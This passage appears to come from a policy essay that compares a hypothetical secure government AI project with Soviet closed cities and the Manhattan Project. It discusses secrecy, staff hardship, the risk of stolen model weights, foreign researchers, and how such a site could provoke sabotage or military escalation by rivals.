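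Isolation made the Soviet closed cities less safe. In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium works, beside the closed city now called Ozyorsk, and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government did not publicly admit it until 1989, so outside scientists could not criticise the plant's methods or easily learn from the accident. Belfield thinks secrecy in general contributed to several Cold War panics by preventing people from checking facts and policies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests safeguards for a closed AI project that the Soviet cities lacked, including a protected channel for dissent and a board of technical experts with legal power to block a training run, though both would depend on the government tolerating them.

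After the Soviet Union collapsed, the cities' dependence on one employer became a serious problem. The state cut its orders and paid wages months late. Staff found it hard to leave because their city had few other jobs and their pay would not cover housing in Moscow. Their best work was secret, so they also could not show it to a new employer. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of the weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70, killed himself after months in which he could not pay his staff. Western grants to former Soviet scientists were partly a response to this hardship.

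AI researchers have far better job prospects elsewhere than Soviet weapons designers did. But ten years of secret work would weaken those prospects, since a researcher with no publications has little to show employers except a job title. A government that built a closed site would probably have to keep paying its staff, or help them into other work, long after it stopped needing them.

### How AI differs from bomb-making

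No private atomic bomb industry existed in 1942, so the American government could build one from nothing. Frontier AI already belongs to private companies with customers and shareholders. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of American economic output, which would now be about $100 billion a year, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The five largest American technology companies are projected to spend about $764 billion in 2026, more than seven times as much. A government would have to buy these businesses, at a cost that Belfield puts in the trillions, or persuade them to join. They would be unlikely to agree to stop serving customers, which usually requires keeping copies of the weights in many data centres outside the guarded site.

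Those copies matter because a stolen model is more useful than a stolen bomb design. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description in 1945 but needed four more years to test a bomb, partly because it had to build reactors and make plutonium. A thief can run a finished model at once. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

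A guarded AI site would also start with fewer secrets to protect than the atomic bomb programme did. American physicists began holding back papers on nuclear fission in 1940, before anyone knew how to build a bomb. AI researchers have published their basic methods for years, and several Chinese developers release their models' weights. A site could protect its newest methods and models, but rivals would already know most of what came before.

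Los Alamos depended on people born abroad, and an AI site would too. Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe had left Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany and had strong reasons to want those governments to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a large fraction of the top researchers at an American AI site to be Chinese nationals, many of whom would have relatives in China, the country the site was meant to outpace. Excluding these researchers would weaken the project, and some might take their skills to China.

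The US government has already tried to restrict foreigners' access to frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a June 2026 directive that required Anthropic to get licences before letting any foreign person, including those in the United States, use its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. A guarded site could identify foreign staff more easily, because it would know its employees much better than Anthropic knew its customers, but it would still have difficulty replacing them.

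### Whether a guarded site calms or provokes rivals

Satellites would make a large AI site much harder to hide than Los Alamos was. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would treat an American desert compound as an attempt to gain permanent dominance, and would sabotage it before it succeeded. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state worried about a rival's project would begin with spying, then turn to secret sabotage and open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centre only as a last resort. They believe fear of this escalation already discourages any state from trying to win outright.

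*Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies a weakness in this reasoning. If a site became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, its rivals could stop it only with missiles, and a missile strike on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war. Better security would then make a crisis more dangerous. *AI 2027* imagines a similar situation in which China isolates its zone from outside networks, American cyberattacks do little damage, and both countries move military forces towards Taiwan.

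Putting data centres far from cities would save lives in an attack, but it might also make leaders more willing to order one. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that risk because their system depends on a believable threat. Scher and colleagues chose not to require remote sites in their treaty, partly because they think inspectors or governments could shut down most data centres without harming people nearby.

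Cold War history suggests that secrecy can delay a rival's reaction and then make it stronger. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. The Soviet test that August shocked Washington, and five months later President Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb.

Governments have also considered attacking rivals' nuclear sites. The United States discussed strikes on China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't carry them out. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq began a larger secret programme spread over several places. An attack on a single AI site could have the same effect, especially if the developers had copies of the weights elsewhere.

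Belfield argues that an American project with allies would frighten China less than a purely American one, because a president could not easily persuade several governments and companies to secretly join a surprise attack. The partners could also show China edited versions of their safety tests. But Belfield would keep China out of the project for fear of spying, and Chinese leaders might see an alliance that controls most of the world's best chips as a greater threat than one country acting alone.

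MIRI's draft goes much further, because American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, in writing and at the site. Each side would get direct evidence of what the other was doing, but its inspectors would also get a close look at the other's code and data, which a guarded site in Aschenbrenner's sense is meant to prevent. A government trying to win a race has little reason to show its rivals enough to reassure them.
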